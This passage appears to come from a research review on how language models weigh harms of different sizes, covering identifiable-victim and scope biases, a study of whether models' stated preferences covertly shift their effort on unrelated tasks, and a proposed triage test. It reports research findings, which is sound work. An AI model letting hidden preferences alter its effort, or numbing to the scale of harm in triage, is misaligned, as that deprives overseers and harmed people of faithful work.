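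Comparing cases side by side doesn't correct every bias. When Raiyan asked models to divide $5 between Rokia and a fund for millions of hungry people, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28 on average. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on allocating money and found that they favoured minorities when rating claimants individually but penalised some of the same groups when ranking them side by side. Comparison seems to help most when cases differ only in size, but real reports also differ in vividness, certainty and blame.

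Newer models may be better at accounting for the size of what is being protected. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested whether models would recommend paying at least as much to protect a whole region's water as to protect one local watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five of eight comparisons, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison. Passing only requires valuing the region no less than the watershed, so a model could pass and still value the region far less than its size would imply if value rose in proportion to area.

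### From answers to work

A model's stated preferences may not affect how it does other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes that included saving the lives of different groups. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the work was judged best. Work for a high-ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A direct request for effort raised the success rate to 77 per cent.

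This is reassuring about hidden motives, but less so about triage, where the model is used for its preference between cases. Marks and Vollberg's results are more relevant to triage. Several of their models rated large and small sums almost alike but still chose the option with the higher expected value in most trials. A company that asks a model for urgency scores might therefore get more numbing than one that asks it to choose between cases.

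None of these studies tested a model on a real queue of harm reports. A company could do so by taking past reports and varying only the number of people harmed and whether the text tells one victim's story. It could then run the model with its usual instructions, once on each report alone and once on batches, and count how many of the largest harms reach the staff who can act on them.
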